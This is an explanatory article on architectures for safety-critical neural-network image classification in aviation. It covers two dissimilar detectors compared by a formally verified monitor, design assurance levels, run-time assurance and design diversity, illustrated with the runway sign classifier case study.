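# Two dissimilar neural networks with a formally verified safety monitor for safety-critical image classification

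## What the architecture is and why it is used

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An object detector finds the separate objects in a picture and returns a label and a bounding box (the rectangle that encloses the object) for each one. Most current classifiers and detectors are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. A training algorithm sets the constants in these calculations, called weights, by adjusting them on labelled examples. When such a program helps control a car, train or aircraft, a wrong label can injure people, so engineers call the function safety-critical.

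One way to use neural networks in a safety-critical function is to run two of them on the same scene. A small conventional program, the safety monitor, compares their answers and passes the result only when they match. Otherwise it inhibits the output, marking it invalid so that nothing downstream acts on it. Each network, together with its own training data, code and hardware, forms a channel. The two channels are dissimilar, meaning that engineers deliberately build them differently so that a single cause is less likely to make both fail. Engineers can prove the monitor correct because it is only a few lines of arithmetic, but nobody can do the same for the networks, which have millions of weights.

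*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes an aircraft system of this kind that detects the signs beside runways and taxiways. The system is a research case study, not a product in service.

### How a detector can be confidently wrong

A classifier usually ends with the softmax function, which turns raw outputs z₁, z₂, … into scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. Suppose a network has two classes, red "mandatory" signs and yellow "information" signs, and its raw outputs for an image are 4 and 1. Softmax gives 0.95 for mandatory and 0.05 for information. It gives the same scores for a picture of a fuel truck if the raw outputs are also 4 and 1. The formula divides the whole score among the network's classes and has no term for how little the image resembles the training data.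 *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) points out that such scores satisfy the axioms of probability but are not guaranteed to match the true chance of being right. Detectors add a score for "no object here", which removes many false boxes, but that score is also learned in training.

A network is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it returns with a score of 0.8 are right. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) measured the calibration of six image classifiers. The older designs, including the widely used ResNet, gave scores that were too high, and far too high on distorted or unusual images. Three newer designs gave scores that were too low on familiar images. ResNet's overconfidence matters for the Runway Sign Classifier because its second network extracts image features with a ResNet, although the study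 tested classifiers rather than detectors. Rescaling the scores after training improved calibration on familiar images but could worsen it under severe distortion.

A neural network can confidently label an object that belongs to none of its classes. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows an example in which a detector whose classes included horses but not giraffes labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. The detector was a Faster R-CNN with a 50-layer ResNet, the same type as the second network in the runway system.

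A detector can also fail by returning nothing, without warning, when an object is present. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) calls this a silent failure. On a standard set of 2,693 photographs containing people, the detector YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the labelled people.

### Why tests and code review cannot rule this out

The first network in the runway system takes images of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values per pixel. With 256 levels for each value, 256^49,152 different images are possible, a number with more than 118,000 digits. Nearly all are noise, but those that could pass for an airport are still far too many to test. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that no finite test set can certify correctness across a complete, potentially large input space.

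Testing supports only weak statistical claims unless the test set is very large. If a network makes no errors on n independent images, its true error rate is below roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tested an earlier, single-network version of the runway system on about 50 real photographs as well as simulated ones (*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*). No errors on 50 photographs would give a bound of about 6%. A bound of one in a million would require no errors on about three million independent images, drawn from the conditions the aircraft will meet.

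In ordinary software, a programmer writes the behaviour as statements, a reviewer traces each statement to a requirement, and a coverage tool reports which statements the tests have exercised. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) explain that these checks reveal little about a neural network, because its code is plain arithmetic that runs in much the same way for every image. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no reviewer can match a weight to a requirement. They cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage, so full coverage is much weaker evidence of thorough testing for a network than for conventional software.

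### The Runway Sign Classifier and its three variants

Aviation addresses such doubts by giving each function a design assurance level (DAL) based on how bad its failure would be. Schumann's *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* gives the levels as A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety effect. The level determines how rigorous the development has to be, and is not a failure rate. For software, the standard DO-178C sets out the required rigor as a list of objectives. *Incorporating Machine Learning Models into Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2024 talk from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, counts 26 objectives at DAL D and 71 at DAL A, and says that 15 of the 71 are incompatible with machine learning. At DAL D, developers may treat a network as a black box and test it against its requirements. From DAL C upwards, the standard also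 covers the software's internal structure, which is where a network's weights start to cause problems.

The same sign detector can fall at different levels, depending on what the aircraft does with its output. Dmitriev and colleagues defined three variants in the single-network study:

- RSC-FB ("flight bag") sounds a signal when it detects a sign and reads the sign out to the pilot. The pilot still looks out of the window and has full control, so a failure is minor and DAL D is enough.
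- RSC-SM ("safety monitor") looks for signs that forbid entry. If the aircraft is moving within a set speed range, the system issues a cockpit warning, and if the pilot does not react it brakes. It is active only during taxiing, and the pilot can override it or switch it off. This variant is DAL C.
- RSC-AU ("autonomy") feeds sign and position data directly into the software that steers an aircraft on the ground without a pilot. It is DAL B or A, depending on the aircraft.

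The name of the middle variant, RSC-SM, can be confusing. In RSC-SM the whole system monitors the taxiing aircraft, while the safety monitor in the architecture is one component that compares two networks. Dmitriev and colleagues added the second network and this component for RSC-SM in 2023.

A forward-facing camera supplies an image, which two networks process in parallel. YOLOv2 is a compact detector that works in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object and then classifies them. Each network returns a bounding box and a class, either mandatory or information. The monitor checks whether the classes match and whether the boxes overlap enough. It measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. If both checks succeed,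 YOLOv2's output goes through. Otherwise, the monitor sets a signal validity flag to FALSE. The single-network design treated each image independently of the previous one.

### What redundancy and monitoring contribute

Redundancy means having more than one component for the same job. Two identical copies of a network would protect against a broken processor but little else, because both copies return the same wrong answer to the same image. Dissimilar redundancy uses components that differ from each other to try to protect against design mistakes as well. It also has a formal benefit in aviation. MathWorks' *Verify an Airborne Deep Learning System* summarises the systems standard ARP4754A as allowing two dissimilar DAL D components to serve a DAL C function together if they are sufficiently independent. Dmitriev and colleagues tried to achieve this independence by using different network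 designs, training data, programming languages and developers for the two channels. However, the channels share one camera, so a dirty lens or fog affects both. A condition that can make both channels fail is called a common cause.

Monitoring means checking a component's output while the system runs. The monitor in this design compares the two networks' outputs and can detect only disagreement between them. It does not examine the image or know the correct classification. Other monitors do examine the image, such as the one Zimmermann and colleagues built, which compares a detector's internal features with those of a second, general-purpose vision model. Among the images that monitor accepted, the share of people detected rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. But it is also a neural network, and proving it correct is as hard as proving the detector correct. Comparing two outputs is a cruder check, but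 it is simple enough to prove correct.

### One holding-position sign, followed through the system

Suppose the aircraft approaches a holding-position sign, the red sign where it must stop until the controller clears it to continue. The sign is 30 pixels wide and 20 pixels high in the image.

If both networks are correct, each returns "mandatory" and a box on the sign. If both boxes are the size of the sign, 30 × 20 pixels, and are offset by 4 pixels horizontally and 2 vertically, they share 26 × 18 = 468 pixels and together cover 600 + 600 − 468 = 732. Their IoU is 468 / 732 ≈ 0.64. This is well above the threshold of 0.32 that Dmitriev and colleagues chose by experiment, so the output passes and the warning function can act on it. Two correct answers can still fail the comparison if both boxes are acceptable but err in opposite directions.

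If one network wrongly returns "information" for the same sign, the boxes still overlap but the classes differ, so the monitor inhibits the output. It also does so if one network returns no box. Because the monitor cannot determine which network is at fault, it discards the right answer along with the wrong one. The braking function then receives no valid sign for that image, even though one network identified the sign correctly. This reduces availability, the share of inputs for which the system gives a valid output.

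Both networks can be wrong on the same image, which is a joint failure, but make different errors. For example, the first might classify the sign as "information" while the second misses the sign and draws a box around a red panel on a service vehicle. Because neither the classes nor the boxes match, the monitor again inhibits the output.

The danger is that both networks can make the same mistake. For example, if low sun washes out the red on a sign where the aircraft should stop, both networks may return "information" with overlapping boxes. Both checks then succeed, and the monitor passes the sign as an information sign. This is an agreed error, a joint failure in which the two wrong outputs match closely enough to pass. A more sophisticated comparison would not help. Nagao and Machida (2026) observe in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* that when a system has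 several detectors, no voting strategy can recover an error that all of them share. The runway system is also more exposed to agreed errors than it may look because it has only two classes. If both networks find the sign and misclassify it, they must give it the same wrong label.

Both networks may also miss the sign. Each then returns an empty list, which is also the right answer for a scene without signs; Dmitriev and colleagues tested for that answer on such scenes. Their 2023 paper does not specify how the monitor treats two empty lists. If it counts them as agreement, "no sign" passes as a valid result, and the omission goes undetected, like any other error on which the networks agree. If it counts them as a failed comparison, the flag is FALSE in every scene without a sign, and the crew can no longer learn anything useful from it. No wrong box gets through under either rule, but the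 crew also gets no useful warning of the missed sign, which the system is meant to provide.

A wrong label passes the monitor only if both networks make the same mistake, but a misplaced box can pass even if only one network is wrong, because the monitor has to tolerate some difference between the boxes. For example, if the second network's box fits the sign exactly and the first network's box is shifted sideways by half the sign's width, the IoU is 0.33 and the misplaced box passes. That box would have counted as an error in the single-network tests, where a correct detection had to overlap the true box by more than 50%.

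### What formal verification covers

Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually by computer, that a design or program satisfies a stated property for every permitted input. The monitor suits it well. For one pair of detections its inputs are two classes c₁ and c₂ and two boxes B₁ and B₂, each with four coordinates. With τ for the threshold, the main property fits on one line:

valid = TRUE ⇒ c₁ = c₂ and IoU(B₁, B₂) ≥ τ

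A proof tool treats the inputs as unknowns, so it can prove that the monitor meets its written specification for every possible input. Dmitriev and colleagues report no such proof for their own monitor, so this is an addition to the published design. If the specification doesn't cover a case, such as two empty lists, the proof won't determine what should happen. It also doesn't show that an answer is correct when both networks agree on it.

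The networks can be at most partly verified. Christensen and colleagues recount how Reluplex, an early proof tool for neural networks, proved ten properties of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, though the computation required grows exponentially with network size. For image networks, the practical target is local robustness, which means that the answer does not change within a defined neighbourhood of a given image. The engineer picks an image and a limit on how far its pixels may vary, and the tool returns one of three results, which MathWorks lists as verified, violated and unproven. A verified result applies only to that neighbourhood, and it does not show that the label is correct. A network that labels a holding-position sign as an information sign is still locally robust if it gives every slightly brightened copy of the picture the same wrong label.

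## Deciding whether two networks and a monitor suit the function

According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), engineers on an aviation project usually define what the aircraft has to do, then work out how severe each failure would be, and only then consider a system architecture. In the second step, the functional hazard assessment, they list the ways each function can fail, describe the effect on the aircraft and the people in it during each phase of flight, and grade the severity. The grade sets the development assurance level (DAL). Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), engineers look for failures at the level of the whole airplane, the system and the single piece of equipment.

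### Losing a function and getting it wrong

A function can fail by stopping or by continuing with a wrong output that nobody notices. Hazard assessments grade the two separately because their consequences can differ greatly. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) gives five guidewords for finding such failures in software: omission, commission, early, late and value. In the runway sign system, an omission is a missed sign and a commission is a sign reported where there is none. A late output arrives after the aircraft has passed the sign, and a value error is a wrong class or a misplaced box.

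In *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén assessed a hypothetical landing aid, the Smart Eye. Pilots landing in haze with an enhanced vision display may descend below certain heights only after identifying particular runway lights, markings or surfaces. The Smart Eye uses neural networks to find these reference objects in infrared and low-light images and reports them to the pilot.

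| Failure | Effect | Severity | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No object found by the decision height | Pilot goes around | Minor | 1 in 1,000 |
| Object lost below the decision height | Pilot goes around | Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Object lost below 100 feet | Pilot goes around | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Object matched to the wrong runway feature | Hard landing or flight into terrain | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion |

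If the function is lost, the aircraft can go around, meaning that it abandons the landing and climbs away, without serious danger. This is the safe state. Going around is riskier close to the ground, so the allowed rate of loss falls by a factor of 100 at each step, but losing the function is never catastrophic. A wrong match is catastrophic because the pilot cannot detect it and will follow the guidance. Above the decision height, the Smart Eye is therefore allowed to lose its output a million times as often as it is allowed to mislead the pilot.

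### What a comparing monitor trades

A monitor that compares two networks replaces many wrong outputs with no output. Suppose, with invented figures, that each network is wrong on 2% of images, that both are wrong on 0.4%, and that both make the same mistake on 0.1%. At least one network is then wrong on 2 + 2 − 0.4 = 3.6% of images. The monitor passes the 0.1% where the networks make the same mistake and inhibits the other 3.5%. Wrong outputs are 20 times rarer than with one network, but the system has no output for one image in 29, not counting correct boxes that overlap too little. Dmitriev and colleagues accepted a loss of about this size when they set their overlap threshold to keep availability above 95%.

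Two networks and a monitor suit a function that has a safe state, provided the system does not have to enter that state too often, but they are a poor choice where losing the function is as dangerous as a wrong output.

Engineers can also use two networks to raise availability. Forsberg and colleagues give the Smart Eye one network for lights and another for surfaces and markings. Detecting either kind of object is enough to continue the descent, so if one network fails in unfamiliar weather, the other can keep the function going. Requiring the networks to agree leaves fewer errors undetected but lowers availability, so a designer with only two networks has to choose between these arrangements.

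The Smart Eye guards against wrong outputs by comparing what its networks find with a database of the known lights, markings and surfaces at each runway. A false object reaches the pilot only if the database is also wrong. Where such a database exists, it may be a better check than a second network, because fog and unusual lighting cannot affect it.

For the runway sign system, the value of the trade depends on the variant and on the kind of error. In RSC-SM, which warns the pilot and can brake, a false "mandatory" could stop the aircraft for no reason. Inhibiting that output removes the hazard and has almost no downside. A false "information" on a sign where the aircraft must stop suppresses the warning, but so does inhibiting the output. The comparison then helps only if the cockpit shows that the output is invalid, so that the pilot knows to look harder. In RSC-AU, which steers without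 a pilot, the natural safe state is to stop, which is safe on most of a taxiway but not halfway across an active runway.

### The alternatives

Comparing two networks is one of several ways to build a trustworthy system around a component that engineers cannot fully trust. The main approaches differ in how the system responds to a fault and in the conditions that response needs to work.

| Architecture | Response to a fault | What it demands |
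|---|---|---|
| Single channel | None | A network that meets the whole safety requirement alone |
| Active channel with monitor | Monitor marks the output invalid | A monitor that can recognise a wrong output |
| Backup channel | Second channel takes over | A first channel that detects its own failure |
| Switch to a conventional controller | Monitor hands over control | A reliable monitor and a simple controller that can keep the system safe |
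| Two networks compared | Monitor inhibits the output | Networks that rarely share a mistake, and a safe state |
| Three channels voted | Majority output goes through | A third dissimilar channel, and a majority that is right |

A **single channel** is the cheapest design and never withholds an output because networks disagree, but its one network must meet the entire safety requirement. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives an illustrative hazard table in which a wrong pitch angle from a learned function is catastrophic and may occur at most once in a billion approaches. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take about three billion independent approaches without an error. Fenn and colleagues note that no broadly accepted way exists to determine failure rates for machine-learning components. They consider a single channel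 acceptable only where the safety requirements are minimal, which fits the flight-bag variant of the sign reader at DAL D.

In the simplest version of an active channel with monitor, the monitor checks each output against a known relationship between inputs and outputs. A range check can reject an impossible temperature, but a simple check of a sign classifier's output cannot reveal a mistake, because "information" is always a possible answer. The monitor can instead check whether the system is inside its operating domain, for example by using a separate sensor to detect poor visibility. This can catch fog, which two compared networks might both misread, but engineers must know which conditions degrade the network. Many monitors that look for unfamiliar images are themselves learned, and unexpected inputs that look ordinary are the hardest to detect.

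A backup channel protects against loss by taking over when the first channel reports that it has failed. This suits a neural network poorly, because its output can be wrong with high confidence. Fenn and colleagues found little evidence that learned perception systems can diagnose themselves. They suggest reversing the usual allocation, so that the network is a DAL C primary and a conventional backup carries DAL A. Even then, the backup helps only after someone or something has noticed the fault.

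**Switching to a conventional controller.** Combining a monitor with a conventional backup gives an arrangement called run-time assurance, or Simplex in one of its older forms. The learned controller runs the system while a monitor watches. When the monitor detects danger, it switches to a simpler controller that engineers have developed to a higher standard. Fenn and colleagues set three conditions for the case in which the monitor, switch and backup must reach DAL A:

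- The learned function must itself reach at least DAL C.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of that function, in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

They think the third condition can be met by isolating the parts from one another, but they are unsure about the first two. Failure to meet the second would also defeat a monitor that compares two networks, because the monitor cannot detect an error when both networks give the same wrong answer.

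*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes two working examples. The first keeps a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm. A neural network normally controls the motor, with a standard linear controller in reserve. The monitor combines the vector x of angles and speeds into one number, xᵀPx, where P is a matrix the engineers calculate in advance. While this number is below 1, the reserve controller should still be able to recover the pendulum. The monitor switches to the reserve controller if the number reaches 1, and returns to the network only when it falls below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching, which could make the system unstable.

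The guarantee is weaker than the formula suggests, because the monitor tests only the present state and a bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery in a single step. Strictly, the monitor should test the predicted next state. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction because time and computing resources were limited and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

Their second example, a small rover that drives down a corridor using a network, is closer to a road vehicle. The monitor measures distances with LiDAR, a laser ranging sensor, and does not use the camera. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the safe controller limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stops it. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within the 100-millisecond sensor cycle. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's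 speed commands, the safe controller limited the speed and the rover finished the course without a collision.

Nesti and colleagues also had to balance safety against availability. They made the side zones smaller than the front ones because larger side zones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor about two metres wide. The experiments covered a course of about 20 metres, so they show that the mechanism works but give little evidence of how often it would fail on a road.

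The rover is easier to monitor than a network that reads signs. A laser can measure the distance to a wall directly, but no comparably simple instrument can detect whether a sign forbids entry. The vehicle can still have a fallback, since a conventional controller can brake an aircraft without reading signs. It is hard to decide when the controller should brake, and comparing the outputs of two networks is one way to do so.

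Safety Nets, a related design by Christensen and colleagues for aircraft collision avoidance, avoids the problem by combining a small network with a lookup table of correct answers. The correct advice is already known for every point on a fixed grid of inputs, so engineers can run the network on the entire grid and use the table to correct its errors. In the best configurations, the network is right on at least 97% of the data. The combination is correct on every grid point and up to almost a thousand times smaller than the full table. No such table exists for camera images because nobody can list their correct labels in advance.

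Nobody can write a specification of the correct output for an image, so the monitor checks one network's output against the other's. It needs to compare only boxes and classes. If the networks failed independently, and each failed once in about 31,600 approaches, they would fail together only once in a billion. About 95,000 error-free approaches per network would support that figure, instead of three billion. But Forsberg and colleagues warn that two diverse networks with the same goal may still miss the same objects and report the same false ones, even if engineers train them differently.

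Fenn and colleagues come closest to this design when they discuss object detectors for collision avoidance. One proposed safeguard enlarges each detected box by a calculated factor so that it contains the whole object, but this doesn't help when the detector misses objects or reports them where there are none. To catch those errors, they suggest a self-checking pair with diversity in both the sensors and the detection. The runway sign system has diversity only in the detection, since both of its networks use the same camera.

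With a third network and a voter that accepts any two matching outputs, the system can continue when one network is wrong. If the invented figures used earlier hold for every pair among the three networks, the voter would give no output on at most 0.9% of images, compared with 3.5% for the two-network system. However, three pairs could now agree on a mistake, sometimes outvoting the only correct network, so undetected errors could rise from 0.1% to as much as 0.3%. Voting therefore mainly improves availability, and it requires a third network that engineers have to make different from the other two.

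### How levels are allocated

In aviation, the case for comparing two networks depends as much on development assurance levels (DALs) as on failure rates. ARP4754A allows two independent DAL D components to implement a DAL C function. Each component is more likely to contain a mistake because it is developed less rigorously, but a dangerous output requires mistakes in both components that have the same effect on the same input.

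In the runway sign system, this architecture lowers the assurance level required of each network to one at which developers may test it as a black box. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, combined the architecture with several verification methods specific to machine learning, so the second network is only part of the case for DAL C. Their earlier work on DAL D assumed supervised learning, meaning training on labelled examples, and a network that does not adapt. A channel that continued to learn in service would therefore need a new justification.

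The reduction applies only to the two networks. The camera, the video pre-processing and the monitor serve both channels, so one mistake in any of them could affect the final output. They therefore have to meet the level required of the whole system. Engineers can develop them with established methods, which is why Dmitriev and colleagues left the camera and pre-processing out of their case study.

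The allocation is valid only if engineers demonstrate this independence. If both networks learned from the same wrongly labelled images, the second would add almost no protection, and a DAL C function would in effect depend on one DAL D component. Six of the runway system's eight architecture requirements therefore specify differences between the channels. These cover the networks' design, data, code and developers, the electronic hardware, and the people who verify each network. Because all six concern how people build and check the channels, meeting them makes shared failures less likely but does not establish how often the finished networks fail together. Forsberg and colleagues single out common mode analysis, the part of the safety assessment that examines shared failures, as challenging for neural networks.

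Fenn and colleagues explain that if engineers have already claimed the DAL reduction for a design's architecture at a higher level, such as the whole system, they cannot claim it again lower down. Suppose an autonomous taxiing function is DAL A, and engineers allocate DAL C to sign reading because an independent DAL A system checks the aircraft's movements. If they then split sign reading into two DAL D networks, they have claimed the reduction twice, and DAL D components are supporting a DAL A function. Fenn and colleagues' first condition for run-time assurance rules this out by setting DAL C as the minimum for the network.

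The function's assurance level limits where the two-network approach can be used. The approach suits RSC-SM, a DAL C function, because its networks need only reach DAL D, one level lower. RSC-AU is DAL B or A, and a learned component under a DAL A function would have to reach at least DAL C, where black-box testing is no longer enough. Christensen and colleagues list runway sign classification among the few applications for which researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to DAL C. They say standard verification methods are insufficient above that level.

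ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, has a similar scheme. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run in the opposite direction, from A (least strict) to D (strictest). According to *Functional Safety Decomposition*, an ASIL D requirement can be split into two ASIL B requirements, one C and one A, or one D and one "QM" (ordinary quality management, with no safety level). The last split resembles the rover, where a conventional component carries the whole safety requirement instead of the learned one.

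As in aviation, the split parts must be independent. But the road scheme also allows engineers to split a requirement whose level they have already reduced. They write the original level in brackets, so B(D) is a B-level requirement that began as D, and they can split it into two A(D) requirements. A two-network design may therefore have an acceptable allocation in a car but not in an aircraft.

### A function without a safe state: the runway alignment study

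In a study for the FAA, engineers at GE Aerospace and related GE companies considered a case where the hazard assessment has the opposite result. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical aircraft that steers itself along the centre of the runway after touchdown. It assumes DAL A for research purposes. The paper is mainly about a way to structure a safety argument, and uses the aircraft system as a test case.

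The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own runway perception unit, which contains an input filter and a neural network. The filter rejects images unlike those in the training data. The network uses the remaining images to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, d, and the angle between the aircraft and the runway, θ. The flight management system receives all three pairs of estimates, determines a correction and sends it to the autopilot.

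The hazard assessment considers loss and error at two levels:

| Level | Loss | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole alignment system | No lateral steering | Incorrect lateral steering |
| Perception units together | No correction data from any unit | Hazardously misleading correction data |

Paul and colleagues grade all four failures as catastrophic during landing, with DAL A as the minimum. An aircraft moving fast along a runway cannot stop steering while two networks disagree, and the study offers no equivalent of going around at this stage. A monitor that inhibited every disputed output would replace one catastrophic failure, a wrong estimate, with another, the loss of the estimate. The input filter has the same weakness, because rejecting an unfamiliar image prevents a wrong estimate but leaves the unit with none. If snow or glare made all three filters reject their images, the unit would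 suffer the loss that the assessment calls catastrophic.

Paul and colleagues used three units because a single unit cannot detect its own mistake on an ordinary-looking image. This is reasonable, since one unit can fail and leave two. They then required the flight management system to announce a failure when the correction data from all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

This requirement does not cover several dangerous cases. If two units agree on a wrong position and the third is right, the three do not all disagree, so there is no alarm. There is also no alarm if all three make the same error. The requirement sets no tolerance for disagreement, although three measured distances will almost never be identical. It also gives the delay in cycles without specifying how long a cycle lasts. At ten cycles per second, the alarm would come after one second. At one cycle per second,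 the rate of the images in the training data, it would take ten seconds, during which an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres.

The study considers one version in which a person can override the autopilot, so the alarm may give a pilot time to take over. It also considers a version with no person in control, where the alarm has no one to alert and the requirement specifies no other action. A complete design would need a way to keep steering after the alarm, such as a backup that does not depend on the cameras.

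The three units also offer less protection against shared errors than one might expect from three units. The study does not list dissimilar networks among its requirements, and it describes only one small network, which other researchers had trained on 179,327 simulated images of one runway. Software reduces each image to a grid of 8 by 16 grey pixels before it reaches the network. The network's error score (the sum of the mean squared errors of its two estimates) was between 2.7 and 3.7 on test images from the morning, afternoon and overcast conditions, but 15.7 on images from the night. If all three units ran this network, darkness would make them all less accurate at once, and the voter could not correct for it. The different camera positions provide some variety, but the training images came only from a camera on the right wing, so the other two units would receive unfamiliar views unless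 engineers retrained their networks.

Paul and colleagues call the redundancy a "simple notional example", and their list of failure conditions is not exhaustive. They do not claim a lower DAL for using three units, because they also assign DAL A to failures of the individual network in their hazard data. Their open questions include how to quantify the failure probability of a machine-learning model, which Fenn and colleagues had identified as an obstacle three years earlier.

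## Making the two networks dissimilar

Engineers can make the two channels differ in architecture, training data, framework and language, hardware, developers, verifiers, sensor and principle of recognition. Each difference removes only some common causes of failure.

### Independent development and enforced difference

Software engineers have used this idea since the 1970s in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program from one specification and a voter compares the results. Baudry and Monperrus (2014), in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, describe two ways to organise it. Random diversity relies on the teams working separately, while enforced diversity requires them to use different algorithms or data structures.

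Having developers work separately reduces shared failures less than one might expect. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a classic experiment in which 27 programmers from two universities wrote the same program without communicating. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues reviewed such experiments and found that a second program typically cut the failure rate by a factor of 10 to 100. This is a large gain, but usually much smaller than it would be if the programs failed independently. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so separate developers make mistakes on the same inputs.

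An invented example shows why enforcing difference can prevent more shared failures than relying on separate teams alone. Suppose half of all images contain glare and the other half rain. Method A produces networks that fail on 10% of glare images and never in rain, while method B does the reverse. Each network then fails on 5% of all images, so if the failures were independent, both networks would fail on 0.25% of images. If two teams work independently but both use method A, their networks both fail on 1% of glare images, or 0.5% of all images. If one team uses method A and the other uses method B, their networks never fail on the same image. The teams are equally independent in both cases, but the second pair has no shared failures because its networks fail under different conditions.

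This reasoning comes from a model by Littlewood and Miller. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) based their experiments on that model in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*. They say it is a common mistake to treat independent development as design diversity. They also point out that a neural network's design decisions emerge from its architecture, data and training method, and people do not choose them directly. Engineers can therefore force the networks to differ only by changing what goes into training or what the channel receives as input.

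| Difference | Common cause it removes | Common causes it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Weaknesses of one network design | Bad training data, unreadable images, some deliberate attacks |
| Training data | One dataset's labelling mistakes, gaps and accidental cues | Conditions missing from both datasets |
| Framework and language | Bugs in one framework or compiler | Lower-level libraries that both frameworks use |
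| Hardware | A design fault in one processor | Shared power supply or cooling |
| Developers | One person's coding and configuration mistakes | Errors in the requirements that both people follow |
| Verifiers | One tester's oversights | A shared test plan with a gap in it |
| Sensor | A dirty lens or broken camera; also fog or darkness if the sensor types respond differently | A hidden, missing or wrongly painted sign |
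| Principle of recognition | Reliance on one cue, such as a red background | A wrong definition of what to report |

### What the runway system varied

Dmitriev and colleagues numbered the runway system's eight architecture requirements RSC-A1 to RSC-A8. The published work covers most of them.

| Requirement | What it demands | What the published work did |
|---|---|---|
| RSC-A1 | Two dissimilar networks that detect signs independently | YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN |
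| RSC-A2 | A monitor that inhibits outputs outside a set tolerance | Implemented |
| RSC-A3 | Different network architectures | One stage with 19-layer DarkNet-19; two stages with 50-layer ResNet50 |
| RSC-A4 | Independent datasets for training and testing | FlightGear images; X-Plane images |
| RSC-A5 | Different programming languages | MATLAB; Python |
| RSC-A6 | Different electronic hardware | Not exercised |
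| RSC-A7 | Different people implement the networks | Different members of one team |
| RSC-A8 | Different people or groups verify the networks | Not reported |

DarkNet-19 and ResNet50 are backbones, the parts of a detector that extract visual features from the image. Dmitriev and colleagues reused YOLOv2 and its FlightGear images from the single-network study. For the second channel, they took a ready-made Faster R-CNN from torchvision, a library for the Python framework PyTorch. They adjusted its input and output layers and left most other settings at their defaults. They generated its training images in X-Plane, another flight simulator, and kept the two datasets in separate repositories so that images from one could not get into the other.

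The study did not test RSC-A6 because it ran the networks as models and did not install them on aircraft hardware. For RSC-A8, the paper mentions peer reviews of the tests but does not say whether different people verified each network.

Besides the camera and its pre-processing, the two channels share the same definitions of the "mandatory" and "information" classes. If those definitions put an unusual sign in the wrong class, both networks learn the mistake.

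Both datasets also follow the same list of data requirements. It specifies three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego), four kinds of weather (fair, rain, snow and fog) and four times of day (dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk). The camera must be 10 to 16 metres from the sign, 1.0 to 1.9 metres above the ground and no more than 2 metres to the side. The list does not include night, so if both developers collect only what it requires, neither network will be trained on images of signs at night, however different the simulators are. Some of the listed conditions may also have few examples. In a table covering at least 552 tagged images, 96 are tagged as fog and 48 as snow.

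All the training images are synthetic, which is another reason the two networks could fail together. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a golf cart that used a YOLO detector to recognise vehicles. In the laboratory they showed it a panel with a car printed on a white background, and the detector often classified the whole panel as a bed. This did not happen in their virtual test environment. Tests in FlightGear and X-Plane could both miss a failure that appears only with a real camera. A team using two simulators should also check whether both take their airport layouts and sign text from the same database.

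Dmitriev and colleagues do not report how often both networks were wrong on the same image, or how much each difference between them contributed. Experiments on other image tasks give some indication.

### How much a different architecture helps

Networks with different architectures often make similar mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared sixteen convolutional networks using a score called error consistency. The score is 0 when two networks' errors overlap only as much as their accuracies would produce by chance, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same images. Networks from the same design family scored higher on average, but scores between families were also very high. The highest score, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18.

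More recent results for detectors are more encouraging. Nagao and Machida ran seven detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and compared all 21 pairs. They counted each missed object and each false detection, then averaged the error rates over the images. YOLOv8n alone was wrong in 19.4% of cases on average. YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, a detector of a different type, were both wrong in only 9.6%. In the three pairs made up of YOLO versions, both detectors were wrong in 14.5% to 15.6%.

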